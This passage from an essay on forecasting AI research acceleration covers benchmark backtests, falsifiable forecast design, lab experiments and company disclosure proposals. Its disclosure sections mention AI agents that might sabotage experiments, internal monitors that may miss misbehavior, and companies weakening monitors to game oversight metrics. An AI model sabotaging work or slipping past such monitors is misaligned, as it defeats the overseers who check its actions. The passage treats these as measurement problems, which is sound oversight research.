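| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The panel was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and missed Cybench by 20 percentage points. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. The formula made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and its RE-Bench forecast was far too low. It had predicted expert-level performance on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI reached that level about a year before the central date. However, the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the formula used data from agents that METR had not tried hard to optimize.

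The panel did worse on events outside the benchmarks. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

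Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how soon AI will replace researchers, because that forecast also depends on how much the benchmarks don't measure.

Surveys about individual skills have predicted some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares an expert survey's forecasts with what happened. Experts expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which had not happened when the article appeared. Averaging the errors across such tasks would hide that software skills came earlier than forecast and physical skills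 came later.

### A test of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues chose their formula by testing six methods on past data. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the test.

The methods started from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two of them predicted benchmark scores directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, using either Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, a single score that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. For release date x, the two steps are

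ability = c·x + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k·ability + f)))

Ability rises in a straight line, while the benchmark score follows the same kind of S-curve as in the ECI. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the leading models at each date. An error of 0.08 is about eight percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
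| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The method that combined release date with PC-1 performed best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo instead for their real forecasts because more of the leading models had Elo ratings. Release date reflects the combined effect of more compute, better methods and everything else that has grown steadily, although it contains no information about how anyone built the model. Training compute did not account for improvements in algorithms or work done after pretraining.

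The advantage applies only to frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the scores of all models, release date came last, with an error of 0.146 against 0.102 for compute, because companies release weak models as well as strong ones. Some test periods were as short as two months. The researchers acknowledge that the backtest provides little evidence about longer forecasts and warn that it did not account for reasoning models. A method that extends the calendar trend cannot predict a new kind of training or a change in research speed.

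### Which forecasts did better

Among forecasts with numbers to compare, those of benchmark scores a year ahead were the most accurate. Forecasts of computing power were also reasonably accurate, though recent ones were too low more often than too high. The largest errors came when forecasters inferred a capability from an input, as Moravec did from hardware in 1988, or guessed how much AI was speeding up research. Simon and Good, who had no trend to extend, were wrong by decades.

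The evidence is too thin to rank the methods with much confidence. The panel came within ten percentage points on three of its five benchmarks, counting 0.1 on RE-Bench as ten points. A method that is this accurate 70% of the time would have a 31% chance of getting exactly three out of five right, and so would a method that is this accurate only half the time. The benchmarks are also not independent, because the same new models raised the scores on all of them.

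The long-range record is even smaller. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all relied on the same growth in computing, so their forecasts are little more than one test of one idea, and two of the three are still unresolved. Only a few of the recent forecasts concerned process speed or something close to it. Amodei predicted the share of code AI would write, but gave no rule for converting a larger share into a capability. Greenblatt predicted how fast engineers would work, and AI 2027 included a figure for the speed of software research. Nobody has yet made enough forecasts from iteration speed, with the conversion to capability stated in advance, to show whether the method works.

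## Designing a test that could prove a forecast wrong

Few people who base forecasts on engineering speed say in advance what would count as failure. Suppose someone says in December 2026, "AI has doubled our pace, so AI will be able to do our research by the end of 2027." If 2027 ends without such an AI, the speaker can reply that the last step was harder than expected, or that AI already does research in some sense. This forecast contains three claims: progress is twice as fast as before, AI is the cause, and this pace will bring the capability by a certain date. Each needs its own test, because any one could be wrong while the others are right.

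### Fixing the terms in advance

The table restates the sentence as a hypothetical forecast that could be proved wrong. A sealed project is one with unpublished results, so no model can have learned them in training.

| Part of the forecast | Loose version | Version that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do our research | Given only the question and the original chip budget, an AI matches the original team's result on at least 20 of 40 sealed projects |
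| Measure | Our pace | The best ECI score of any public model, using the benchmarks on the list on January 1, 2027 |
| Baseline period | Before | April 2024 to December 2025, when the best score rose by 15.5 points a year |
| Slope | Doubled | 31 points a year during 2027, with anything below 25.6 counting as a failure |
| Date of judgement | By the end of 2027 | December 31, 2027, counting only models released by then |

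In this version, "our" means the whole industry. A test of a claim about one company should use only that company's models, because whichever company is ahead sets the industry record.

The slope and the capability are scored separately. If the index rises by 31 points but AI fails the sealed projects, the forecaster misjudged how high a score research requires. If AI passes the projects but the index rises by only 20 points, the forecaster reached the right date through faulty reasoning.

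The forecaster also has to choose the method of analysis beforehand. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic ranged from a 1.1-fold to a 2.9-fold acceleration, so someone who chose among them afterwards could reach almost any verdict. Epoch AI's April report guarded against this by preparing each dataset in four ways, for example with only record-setting models or with all the main named releases. Its broad conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single observation changed which curve predicted best. A forecaster could make this check a rule and call the result undecided if removing one model reverses it.

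A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast hard to judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under a given policy or level of investment. The invented forecast could be declared void if a leading developer stops training for more than three months. Without a limit set beforehand, the forecaster could blame a miss on any short delay.

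Even a clear miss may be only weak evidence against the forecaster's method. Suppose one forecaster gives the capability a 70% chance, another gives it 20%, and a reader initially trusts their methods equally. If the capability does not arrive, the reader should still give the first forecaster's method a 27% chance of being the better one (0.3 divided by 0.3 + 0.8). Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts. Checkpoints every few months would supply more, provided each period is long enough to show a change of pace.

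### How many months of releases it takes

How long a test must run depends on how far models' scores scatter around the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the scores of the 11 models that set an ECI record between April 2024 and November 2025, roughly one every two months. A straight line fitted to those scores has a typical error of about 1.7 points.

Against a baseline of 15.5 points a year, a 1.3-fold acceleration means 20.2 points a year and a twofold acceleration means 31. The simplest rule is to split the difference and call anything above 25.6 a doubling. The uncertainty of a slope fitted to new models is

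standard error = 1.7 / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where t is each model's release date in years. With one model every two months for a year, there are seven models. Their distances from the middle of the year are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of a year, with one model on each side except at 0. The squares add up to 0.78, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points a year.

The baseline is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for it runs from 13 to 18 points a year, which implies a standard error of about 1.5. The last column of the table includes this uncertainty, while the column before it treats the baseline as exact.

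| Months of releases | Models | Standard error of the new slope | Chance of a wrong verdict, exact baseline | Chance of a wrong verdict, uncertain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7.2 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 12% | 15% |
| 8 | 5 | 3.2 | 5% | 9% |
| 12 | 7 | 1.9 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 18 | 10 | 1.1 | under 0.1% | 2% |

It takes about a year of releases to tell a 1.3-fold acceleration from a twofold one with less than a 5% chance of error. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, a forecaster who made the call after four months would wrongly announce a doubling about a quarter of the time.

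Waiting longer reduces the standard error more than adding models does. Doubling the number of models within the same period cuts it by a factor of about 1.4, while doubling the period at the same release rate cuts it by about 2.8. But waiting does not reduce uncertainty about the baseline. By the same method, a forecaster trying to tell a 1.3-fold acceleration from none would still be wrong about 9% of the time even after an unlimited wait.

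These figures are somewhat optimistic. They are based on the assumption that each model's distance from the trend is independent of the previous model's, but a company that jumps ahead may hold the record for several releases. If the scatter were 2.5 points instead of 1.7, the chance of error after a year would be about 8%.

### What the rival explanations predict

A slope of 31 points a year would confirm the pace without showing what caused it. Faster engineering may be producing capability, compute may be setting the limit, or the code counts and benchmark scores may be rising without much real progress. These explanations imply different outcomes in several situations that someone could observe or arrange.

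| Observation | If speed passes through to capability | If compute limits capability | If the measures mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers get faster while compute for experiments stays fixed | Capability growth speeds up and stays faster as uplift rises | Growth speeds up a little, then stops responding | Merged code and familiar benchmark scores rise, but little else does |
| Researchers get more chips but no faster tools | Moderate gain | Large gain, especially for teams that already have the best AI | Scores may rise, mostly on familiar tests |
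| Models take tests their developers have never seen | Scores rise as fast as on familiar tests | Both sets of scores slow down together | Scores rise much more slowly than on familiar tests |
| People outside the laboratory use the models to make discoveries | Discoveries speed up in many fields | They speed up where checking an idea is cheap, but not where it takes large experiments | The pace hardly changes |
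| Teams repeat old research projects with new tools | Projects finish much sooner | People work fewer hours but wait just as long for results | Teams write more code and finish at about the same time |

The existing evidence is mixed, and more than one explanation can be partly right. Progress on WeirdML, which uses unusual problems and allows few attempts, did not speed up, as we would expect if measures showing faster progress were misleading. But the sharp rise in discovered software vulnerabilities suggests that real abilities also grew.

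Unseen tests are the easiest of these observations to arrange. A testing organization could write its questions in matched pairs, publish one of each pair and seal the other. If estimated ability then rose by 20 points on the published questions but only 12 on the sealed ones, familiarity with the published questions would explain 40% of the apparent gain. Models from 2024 and 2025 would have to take the sealed test too, to provide a baseline. Sarma and colleagues want organizations outside the AI companies to run such tests under strict access controls. They also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a test for a 2027 forecast should start out very hard.

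Faster progress on agent benchmarks could look like a feedback loop in AI research but have a narrower cause. After Claude Mythos Preview's high score, the writer Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that models might be learning general skills for working as agents, which would keep speeding up progress on those benchmarks. A feedback loop that makes researchers faster should also speed up other work, such as improvements in pretraining efficiency. A forecaster could therefore distinguish the two explanations by recording in advance which results do not depend on agent skills.

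Some public contests already hold compute fixed, but their records can become too short to leave room for large speedups. In the NanoGPT speedrun, training became about 6.5 times as fast each year on the same eight chips. Doubling that pace on a log scale means a 42-fold speedup in a year, which would cut the record from 86 seconds to about two. The contest would need a larger model or a harder target before it could test a claim that the pace will double.

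### Experiments inside a laboratory

The most direct test of whether AI speeds up research is to give it to some research teams and not to others at random. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* proposed that laboratories run surveys and randomized trials to measure the productivity of staff who use AI. Few researchers would now give up AI for months, as METR found when developers refused to work without it. But a company could give each new model to a random half of its teams six weeks before the rest. Like METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, this would measure only the gain from one model to the next.

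The experiment should compare whole teams, because colleagues on one project share code and ideas. It should measure a result other than code, such as how far each team reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a sealed test. Teams still waiting for the new model could benefit from what the others discover, which would make the gain from the model look too small.

The number of teams needed depends on how much their output already varies. Suppose a typical team's output is within a factor of 1.65 of the average, or 0.5 on a natural-log scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, a company would need about 18 teams if AI doubled their output and about 114 if AI raised it by 30%. A large laboratory could probably run the smaller trial.

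Randomizing compute as well would address the dispute over bottlenecks. Each team would get either the older or the newer AI, and either its normal chip budget or twice as much. The table assumes that the newer AI makes researchers three times as productive. It compares Greenblatt's rule, which has an elasticity of 1, with a CES function with the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5.

| Elasticity between labor and compute | AI | Output with normal compute | Output with double compute | Gain from doubling compute |
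|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.37 times |
| 1 | Newer | 1.83 | 2.50 | 1.37 times |
| 0.5 | Older | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 times |
| 0.5 | Newer | 1.58 | 2.45 | 1.55 times |

Extra chips help teams with the newer AI more than teams with the older one if compute is a bottleneck, but help both equally if labor can replace compute easily enough. The difference between 1.29 and 1.55 is small, so detecting it under the same assumptions would take more than 900 teams. It would be more practical to have each researcher do short, fixed research tasks under all four conditions. METR's second productivity trial covered more than 800 tasks, so an experiment of this size is possible, although short tasks provide less evidence about research that needs large training runs.

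A company could also repeat old projects, chosen at random from its 2024 records and including ones that failed. It would give the original questions and chip budgets to people using AI who do not know the answers. It should compare hours of work, chip-hours and calendar time separately. If people needed a tenth of the hours but the project still took three months, faster coding would not have brought the result forward. The company would have to keep the original results away from the AI, which may have seen them in training or could find them in the company's files.

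Existing tests of this kind provide only part of the answer. In CORE-Bench, a model must use the code and data behind a published paper to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. But rerunning a finished study is much easier than working out what to do in the first place.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a closer comparison, from April 2026. Nine AI agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and recovered 97% of the performance gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many working hours. The agents did better, but one problem with a clear score cannot show how much they would speed up a whole research program.

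### What companies could disclose

Outsiders cannot run these experiments, so they depend on what companies publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this information "patchy" and finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated research. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to improve the information available to outsiders.

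*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together, because none tracks automation perfectly. They include tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, automatic tracking of how researchers spend their time, and records of how much compute goes to each activity. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments.

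In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements and published the company's own figures: how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

The table lists the disclosures most useful for testing a forecast. Some of the ways to game them are inferred from how the measure works rather than taken from either proposal.

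| Disclosure | What it could reveal | How a company could game it | Who would need access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks (March) | Whether AI could take over more of the work | Train on similar tasks, or leave out weak results | Independent testers with sealed tasks |
| Researchers' time (March) | The share of work that is coding, which Kwa's uplift estimate depends on | Track only some teams, or relabel activities | An auditor with anonymized records |
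| Compute efficiency (March) | The speed of algorithmic progress | Choose benchmarks that favor its newest methods | An auditor with training records |
| Computing's share of research spending (March) | Whether machines are replacing labor | Move costs between accounts | A financial auditor, and governments in confidence |
| Allocation of compute (both) | Whether more experiments explain the progress | Relabel experiments, use outside chips or report an unusual week | An auditor with chip logs, and governments in confidence |
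| Share of research led by AI (September) | How far automation has gone | Change the model that grades the work, or how it divides work into tasks | Testers who can regrade the original records |
| Oversight of agents (September) | Whether human review is holding agents back | Use a monitor that rarely raises an alarm | An independent team that plants known misbehavior |

A company may want a metric of automation to look high to impress investors, or low to help it avoid regulation or stay below its own safety threshold.

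Anthropic grades its research on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI proposed in June. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Epoch AI rated more than sixty research tasks on this scale and called the ratings "quite subjective".

In Anthropic's first results, the widely reported 26% was the share of work at level 4 in August. The Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) adds that more than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. At least 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, one level short of counting as led by AI. If a new grading model moved one in five of those tasks up a level, the share led by AI would rise from 26% to about 39% without any change in the work.

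The choice of level also affects whether a warning sign has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink longer timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. By August, Anthropic had already passed that threshold if the phrase means level 3, but was about halfway there if it means level 4.

In the same month, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitors covered all agent actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. So few reviews are very unlikely to slow the agents down. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss misbehavior. The Korean summary lists the detection rate for known misbehavior among the figures outsiders would need.

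Anthropic reported that 6% of the compute it used for AI research between July 13 and 20 went to safety. For research led by AI, the share was 12%. These figures cannot show whether compute caused the company's acceleration, because they include neither total compute nor its growth. Testing that would require monthly totals of chip-hours used for experiments, starting before October 2025.

Compute is nevertheless a promising place to start. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify it. A company would log the owner, chip type and hours used for every job on its chips, and classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. Every two weeks, it would publish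 the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would then check the results.

Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will misclassify capabilities work or use chips that the log does not cover. The random sample helps detect misclassification. If a tenth of the supposedly unrelated compute were really for capabilities, a sample of 30 drawn in proportion to compute would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the true share were 2%, the sample would miss it more than half the time. The auditor would also have to recognize the project from its description. Dean and Larsen think the basic system is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

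Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect compute and spending figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets but hide the differences between companies that help identify causes. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk teams have. The evaluators' findings would be more useful to forecasters if Anthropic agreed beforehand which figures they could publish, since it redacted most of METR's key evidence.

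Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to report such figures unless its competitors do. A common format would also let forecasters combine the numbers. Suppose audited records showed that algorithmic progress was running twice as fast as in the baseline period. If experiment compute had stayed on its earlier trend, Greenblatt's rule would imply an uplift of 3.5. If experiment compute were instead twice what that trend predicted, the implied uplift would be only 2.
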